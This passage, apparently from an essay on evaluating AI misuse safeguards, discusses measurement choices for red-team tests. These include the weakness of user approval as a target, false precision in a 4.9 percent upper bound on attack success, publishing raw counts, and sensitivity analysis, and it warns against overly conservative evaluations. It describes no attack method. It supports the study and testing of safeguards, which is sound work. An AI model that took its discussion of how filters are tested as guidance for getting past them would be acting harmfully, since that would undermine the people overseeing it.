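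User approval is a worse target than a published set of attacks. A filter that learns to block the published attacks at least stops those, whereas a company can raise approval by making refusals more polite, without stopping any attacks.

False precision is harder to avoid. An upper bound of 4.9 percent is less exact than it looks, because it depends on who the testers were, how long they had and what the judge counted as usable instructions. Owners should publish the raw counts so that readers can apply their own assumptions. They should also vary the doubtful numbers to see whether the conclusion changes, as FAR.AI did with its dollar estimates. In the invented uplift example, changing one doubtful number reversed the decision, so a developer in that position would need a stronger safeguard or better data before release.

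Choosing the most pessimistic value for every guess isn't a good solution either. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluations can be so conservative that they raise false alarms and burden companies for no benefit.
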